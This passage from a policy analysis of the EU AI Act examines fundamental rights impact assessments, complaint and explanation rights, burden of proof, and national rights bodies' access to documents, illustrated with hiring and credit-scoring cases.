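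These are sensible questions for a deployer to ask. But the template in Article 27(5) is meant to help deployers comply with existing duties, and it can't restore a prohibition that the legislators left out. Article 27 would not stop a city from going ahead even if it answered every question badly.

ENNHRI argued for consultation on the grounds that people who know discrimination law, or who live with a system's effects, will notice risks that the deployer misses. But a small equality body could spend all its time replying if every employer using a hiring tool had to ask it for comments. The Parliament's draft reduced this problem by making consultation optional for small companies. In 2025, ENNHRI asked only for "select input" from rights authorities, with legal and rights expertise in the deployer's own team.

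Enforcement is weak as well. The Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for breaches of certain provisions, but Article 27 isn't one of them, so the penalty for skipping a FRIA depends mainly on national law.

Under the 2026 amendment, if a data protection impact assessment already meets one of the duties in Article 27, the deployer may refer to the relevant section or copy it into the FRIA. EDRi accepted that this could avoid duplication but feared that deployers would claim that the data protection assessment covered everything. The wording should prevent that if authorities read the assessments they receive, because a cross-reference counts only for a duty that the data protection assessment has met. ENNHRI had raised a related worry in 2025, that organisations would hand the whole task to their data protection officers to save time.

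### Sorting CVs and scoring borrowers

Suppose a private furniture maker buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The software is high-risk because Annex III lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Its provider can't use the exemption from that classification, even if a manager makes every final decision, because the software profiles people by estimating how well each would do the job. The provider must meet the full requirements and register the software. The furniture maker must follow the instructions, assign someone competent to oversee the software, and tell applicants and staff about it.

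The furniture maker does not need a FRIA because it is a private company that provides no public service. A town hall using the same software would need one. The furniture maker will probably still have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. If the software only removed duplicate applications, the provider could probably exempt it from high-risk classification as a narrow procedural tool, but would still have to register it.

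A private bank's system for scoring loan applicants is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud, and credit scoring is clearly profiling. The bank must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, because Article 27 specifically covers deployers of credit-scoring systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27* sets out.

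The bank must describe where in its lending process it will use the score, and how often. It must identify the groups likely to be affected, such as recent immigrants with little credit history, and the specific risk to them, perhaps that the model scores a short history as if it were a bad one. It must also explain which staff can override the score and what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how a rejected applicant can complain. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority but does not have to publish them.

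Treating the bank and the furniture maker differently is easier to defend on cost than on rights. Employers far outnumber banks, and many employers are small. But losing a job to a biased ranking can harm someone as much as losing a loan, and Equinet and ENNHRI had warned that the private sector was as much a source of AI discrimination as the public sector. Some borderline cases also remain, especially private companies that provide public services, and in 2025 ENNHRI asked the Commission to clarify which of these companies must carry out a FRIA.

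### Delays, guidance and research

The rules on classification and fundamental rights impact assessments now apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027. The amendment did not formally postpone the registration article, but providers have little to register until Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk.

The delay may have effects beyond its 16 months, because under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the start date falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank introduces its scoring system in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, it may never have to carry out a FRIA. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. EDRi warned that the exemption gives providers a reason to launch early. Software rarely stays the same for long, so this advantage may be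 temporary, depending on which updates count as significant.

The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification are also late. They were due by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026), but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). Consultation ran until 23 July, and according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not bind the courts, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

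The FRIA template was also still a draft in mid-November 2026, when the European Commission was collecting comments on it (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). In 2025, ENNHRI had asked for public consultation on the template. Meanwhile, the Danish Institute for Human Rights, an ENNHRI member, wrote an alternative with ECNL. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* takes deployers, mainly public authorities, through the process in five phases.

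ENNHRI also objected to the Act's exemption for research, with little success. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended law, the Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, or to research and testing before a system reaches the market. The second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company can therefore develop an emotion recognition prototype in its laboratory without the Act applying, although data protection law still does. A trial on passengers in a railway station is a real-world test, so the second exclusion would not cover it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives EU-funded researchers advice on assessing effects on rights, but does not legally oblige them to follow it.

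## Complaints, remedies and independent oversight

The rules on classification and impact assessments protect people only if someone enforces them. A person harmed by an AI system may need four legal rights: to complain to an authority, to receive a decision on the complaint, to go to court, and to know that an AI system was involved in a decision about them and why that decision was made. The AI Act provides a broad right to complain and, in part, the right to know about the system's involvement and the reasons for the decision. It adds little to the rights to receive a decision on a complaint and to go to court.

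ENNHRI based its demands on Article 47 of the EU Charter, which guarantees an effective remedy before a court to anyone whose rights under EU law are violated. The legislators thought that existing law largely met that standard. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 170*, EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems harm, and the right to complain is in addition to these. Discrimination, data protection and liability law all apply to AI, but people can hardly use them if they don't know that a system was involved or can't prove what it did.

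### Complaints to an authority

The Parliament's draft Article 68a let people complain only about a system that related to them. Equinet and ENNHRI wanted NHRIs, equality bodies, trade unions and campaign groups to be able to complain in their own name, without an identifiable victim, because victims often cannot tell that AI has violated their rights.

The final law grants this. Article 85, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024), allows "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act to complain, even if the breach does not affect them. Most organisations plainly qualify as legal persons, but some NHRIs are organs of the state without separate legal personality and might have to argue that they qualify.

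ENNHRI probably did not cause this. The Council had included much the same right in its December 2022 position, nine months before the Common Position. In July 2023, campaigners also asked for public interest organisations to be able to make standalone complaints (Amnesty International, *Civil society AI Act trilogues statement*, 2023).

Under Article 85, the authority must take a complaint into account in its market surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures, but the Act does not require it to investigate, reach a decision or reply by a deadline. The Parliament's draft would have required the authority to inform the complainant of the complaint's progress and outcome, and draft Article 68b would have let the complainant go to court if the authority failed to do so within three months. The GDPR already gives people similar rights against data protection authorities.

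The Hermes Center (2026), a digital rights group, points out that the Act leaves the details of the complaint procedure to member states, so complainants may fare differently from country to country. In some countries, general administrative law will require the authority to answer.

The weak duty to deal with complaints comes from product safety law, where complaints help regulators find dangerous goods. This approach has some merit, since an authority with few staff could otherwise spend all its time deciding minor complaints. But it offers little remedy to someone who has lost a job or a loan. A complaint must also allege a breach of the AI Act, and a system can discriminate without breaching it.

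### Notice and reasons

Under Article 26(11), an organisation that uses a high-risk system with a listed use to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. This duty starts in December 2027 with the other high-risk rules. When the police use such systems, a separate data protection directive governs what they must disclose and lets them withhold information to protect an investigation.

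Article 86 gives people a right to have the deployer explain an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They don't have to prove the harm before asking.

The Parliament's draft Article 68c covered every high-risk system, whereas the final right covers only those with a use listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The draft also entitled people to the related input data. Without those data, a rejected job applicant might learn that the software scored their experience as too short, but not that it had missed two years of their employment history.

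An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that Article 86 can be useful even if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation. Article 86 probably adds most when a person makes a decision with a system's help. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions mostly cover those made without meaningful human involvement, while Article 86 also applies when a manager reads a system's ranking and then chooses. Enforcement of Article 86 is less certain, because the Act sets an EU-wide maximum fine for failing to give notice under Article 26 but not for refusing an explanation under Article 86.

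The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no right to an explanation. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, takes credit for calling for one in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). ENNHRI and Equinet did not ask for one in their joint 2023 papers.

### Going to court and proving the case

The AI Act gives people no new right to sue a provider or deployer for damages, but it makes collective action easier in some cases. Article 110 adds the Act to the laws covered by the EU's Representative Actions Directive, which lets organisations and public bodies approved by a member state sue a business that harms consumers' collective interests. They can seek an order to stop the practice, or compensation.

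Equinet and ENNHRI found this too narrow, because rights violations are not only consumer problems. The directive might help borrowers whom a bank's credit model treats unfairly, but it would not help residents whom a council wrongly flags for benefit fraud, because they are not the council's consumers. Job applicants are not obviously an employer's consumers either. The Parliament's draft Article 68d had the same limit, so the networks were asking for more than either legislator had offered.

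EU equality law fills part of the gap. In *Feryn* (2008), a case that a Belgian equality body brought against an employer, the Court of Justice held that discrimination can exist without an identifiable victim. Under the 2024 directives on equality bodies, member states must let these bodies take part in court proceedings, but can choose whether that includes suing in their own name. The directives do not apply to NHRIs that are not also equality bodies.

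ENNHRI also wanted the burden of proof to shift to the company, because the company usually holds the evidence. The AI Act contains no such rule. In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some circumstances, presume that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The claimant would still have had to prove the harm and, in most cases, the fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

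The withdrawal matters less for discrimination than for other harms. EU equality directives already shift the burden of proof once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice required an employer with an opaque pay system to justify it once an employee had shown that women earned less on average. A job applicant could make a similar argument about an opaque ranking tool, but would first need figures on who applied and who got an interview. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to such information, although a court may take into account the employer's refusal to disclose it.

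There is no equivalent general rule for complaints about privacy or the right to a fair trial. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, eases the burden of proof only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, and not for discrimination alone.

### Market surveillance authorities and rights bodies

Because individuals struggle to detect and prove these harms, ENNHRI wanted public bodies with rights expertise to share in oversight. It asked the legislators to require the Act's enforcers to cooperate with NHRIs, and to give both enough money and staff. Equinet (2023) went further that July. It wanted equality bodies to be able to order a product's correction, withdrawal or recall. It also wanted market surveillance authorities to consult equality bodies on discrimination complaints.

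The final Act leaves the power to order corrections with market surveillance authorities and gives fundamental rights bodies access to information. As adopted in 2024, Article 77 let these bodies obtain any documentation the Act required about the use of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if they needed it for their mandate. According to the European Commission's *Article 77*, the documents had to be in accessible language and format, and a body only had to inform the market surveillance authority of its request. If the documents did not show whether someone had breached fundamental rights law, the body could make a reasoned request for the authority to test the system, a right that remains unchanged. The authority had to organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the body.

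Market surveillance authorities also have three duties to these bodies:

- **Serious incidents.** Under Article 73(7), an authority that receives a report of a serious incident involving a breach of fundamental rights law must inform them.
- **Risky systems.** Under Article 79(2), an authority that finds a risk to fundamental rights while evaluating a system must inform them and fully cooperate with them.
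- **Compliant systems.** Article 82 lets an authority order changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement of the Act but still endangers rights. It must consult the relevant rights body first.

Equinet had asked for authorities to "inform immediately" and "cooperate fully". The final law requires them to cooperate but not to inform immediately. Most of this framework predates the networks' papers, since the Commission's 2021 proposal already included access to documents, testing on request and a duty to inform rights bodies of risks. ENNHRI was mainly defending and extending the Commission's provisions.

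The legal commentary *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* (Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler, 2025) finds that the article leaves important questions open, including which bodies qualify, what testing they can request and how the authorities will work together. It argues that the duty of sincere cooperation under the EU treaties should bind all of them. The question of which bodies qualify matters to NHRIs because Article 77 covers those that "supervise or enforce" obligations under EU rights law. An NHRI that mainly advises its government may fit that description less easily than a data protection authority does.

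Each member state had to publish its list of Article 77 bodies by 2 November 2024. Ireland named nine, including its NHRI, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC). Article 70 requires states to fund their market surveillance authorities adequately and to staff them with people who understand fundamental rights, among other subjects, but Article 77 sets no such requirement for the listed bodies. IHREC's *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025) still asked for official guidance to recognise that these new functions needed stable funding.

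IHREC also wanted authorities to report serious risks on the same or next working day, and to refer possible rights problems before deciding whether to open a formal evaluation. It argued that documentation should count as insufficient, and so justify a test, if it lacked information such as error rates for different protected groups. These suggestions are useful because the Act sets no deadlines for this cooperation.

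### The change to Article 77 in 2026

The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how rights bodies obtain documents. Under the new text, they must ask the market surveillance authority, which must grant access and, if necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer without undue delay.

Equinet and ENNHRI opposed the new arrangement in the March 2026 statement that the College voor de Rechten van de Mens passed on. They feared that market surveillance authorities would delay requests or filter the information, and that rights bodies would depend on those authorities' capacity and willingness to act. They also saw a possible conflict with the Paris Principles and with the 2024 equality directives, which require states to give equality bodies effective access to information. IHREC called the arrangement "procedural gatekeeping".

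According to Recital 36 of the amending regulation, legislators wanted to clarify which bodies benefit from Article 77 and to reinforce their cooperation with market surveillance authorities. The new text also mentions streamlining procedures. A single channel could reduce duplicate requests, which IHREC itself had warned Ireland's nine bodies might send to companies. IHREC had suggested a national gateway for notifications and cooperation, but a gateway can coordinate requests without replacing the right to make them directly.

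Under Recital 36, rights bodies also keep any power they have under other EU or national law to request information directly from companies, which answers much of the legal objection. The loss therefore falls mainly on NHRIs with weak powers at home, for which Article 77 would have been most valuable.

The networks also objected to the conditional wording on access and to a new duty on rights bodies and market surveillance authorities to assist each other, which they wanted moved to a recital. The legislators kept both in the article, but with wording that protects the rights bodies' independence. Although the networks had asked for a duty to cooperate throughout 2023, their worry about a mutual duty is reasonable, since a small NHRI may have to answer an authority's requests without extra staff.

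The amendment also widened access, which IHREC welcomed. Article 77 no longer applies only to the high-risk uses in Annex III. A rights body can now ask for the document in which a provider explains why it considers its system exempt under Article 6(3). This partly makes up for the removal of providers' reasons for claiming exemption from the public register.

### The AI Office and general-purpose models

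In 2023, Equinet and ENNHRI wanted independent experts who understood equality and other rights to vet all foundation models, not just the most powerful ones. They also asked that the AI Office share technical documentation with rights bodies, notify them of risks and accept complaints. Equinet's companion paper proposed adding the complaint route to draft Article 68a.

The 2024 Act kept the tiers they opposed. All providers of general-purpose AI models have duties on documentation and copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them and reduce such risks, which can include risks to fundamental rights. The Act does not require an outside expert to approve a model before release, although the AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate one. Article 89 gives companies that build products on a model, but not NHRIs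 or members of the public, an express right to complain to the Office about the model's provider.

The networks justified vetting every model by referring to "proven systemic harm", but their statement cited no evidence of it. Testing a model's effect on rights is also difficult before anyone knows how the model will be used. A tester could find that a model associates certain names with certain jobs, but could not tell how a hiring tool built on it will treat applicants. But one biased model can affect hundreds of tools, and their makers may have no way to correct it.

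The 2026 amendment created a complaint route for some AI systems, but not for AI models. The AI Office alone now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. It also supervises AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for regulated products, critical infrastructure, and certain police, border, financial and court systems. They also supervise deployers, unless the deployer is the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group.

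Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office may act on a complaint received under Article 85, but it does not have to. When a national authority sends a reasoned request, the Office must say within four months whether it will act. No such deadline applies to ordinary complaints, so an NHRI may do better to persuade its national authority to send a request.

The amendment gives the AI Office the role and responsibilities of a market surveillance authority for these systems. Rights bodies can therefore argue that the Office must also share documents with them and notify them of risks. The European Union has promised the Office adequate resources, but Recital 29 of the amending regulation mentions only staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise", not staff with knowledge of equality or human rights.

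### A hiring tool with no named victim

Suppose a trade union tells an NHRI that a supermarket chain's CV-ranking software rarely shortlists people over 50. The union has heard this from several branches but cannot name a rejected applicant. The NHRI is on its country's Article 77 list.

| Step | Under the 2024 text | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Get the documents | Ask the chain or the software's provider, and inform the market surveillance authority | Ask the authority; approach the companies directly only under other law |
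| Have the software tested | Send the authority a reasoned request if the documents are insufficient | Same |
| Complain without a victim | To the authority | Same, or to the AI Office if the provider built the software on its own group's model |
| Get a decision on the complaint | No right under the Act | Same |
| Go to court | Only under other law | Same |

No NHRI ever used the power in the first row, because the amendment replaced the original Article 77 six days before it was due to apply on 2 August 2026. Neither version would have helped the NHRI much in late 2026, because the provider does not have to produce the technical documentation for a hiring tool until December 2027. A complaint that the software fails the high-risk requirements would also be premature until then.

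For now, the NHRI has to rely on other law. If it is also an equality body, it can use its powers of inquiry to ask the chain how many people in each age group applied and how many got an interview. A large gap in interview rates between age groups could be enough to shift the burden of proof in court, if national law lets the NHRI sue without a victim. If it has no such powers, it may have to pass the case to an equality body or a data protection authority.

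From December 2027, the Act should be more useful, unless the software is exempt from the new rules because it was already on the market. The NHRI could obtain the technical documentation through the market surveillance authority. If this gave the software's overall accuracy but no results by age, the NHRI could request a test, perhaps using pairs of CVs that differ only in the year of graduation. If the test revealed bias, the authority could order the provider to correct or withdraw the software, even if it met all the Act's requirements.

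None of this would compensate the applicants the software had already rejected. They would have to find out that it had ranked them and then sue under equality law. The NHRI's test results could help them prove their case, but the Act's confidentiality rules may limit how much evidence the institution can share.
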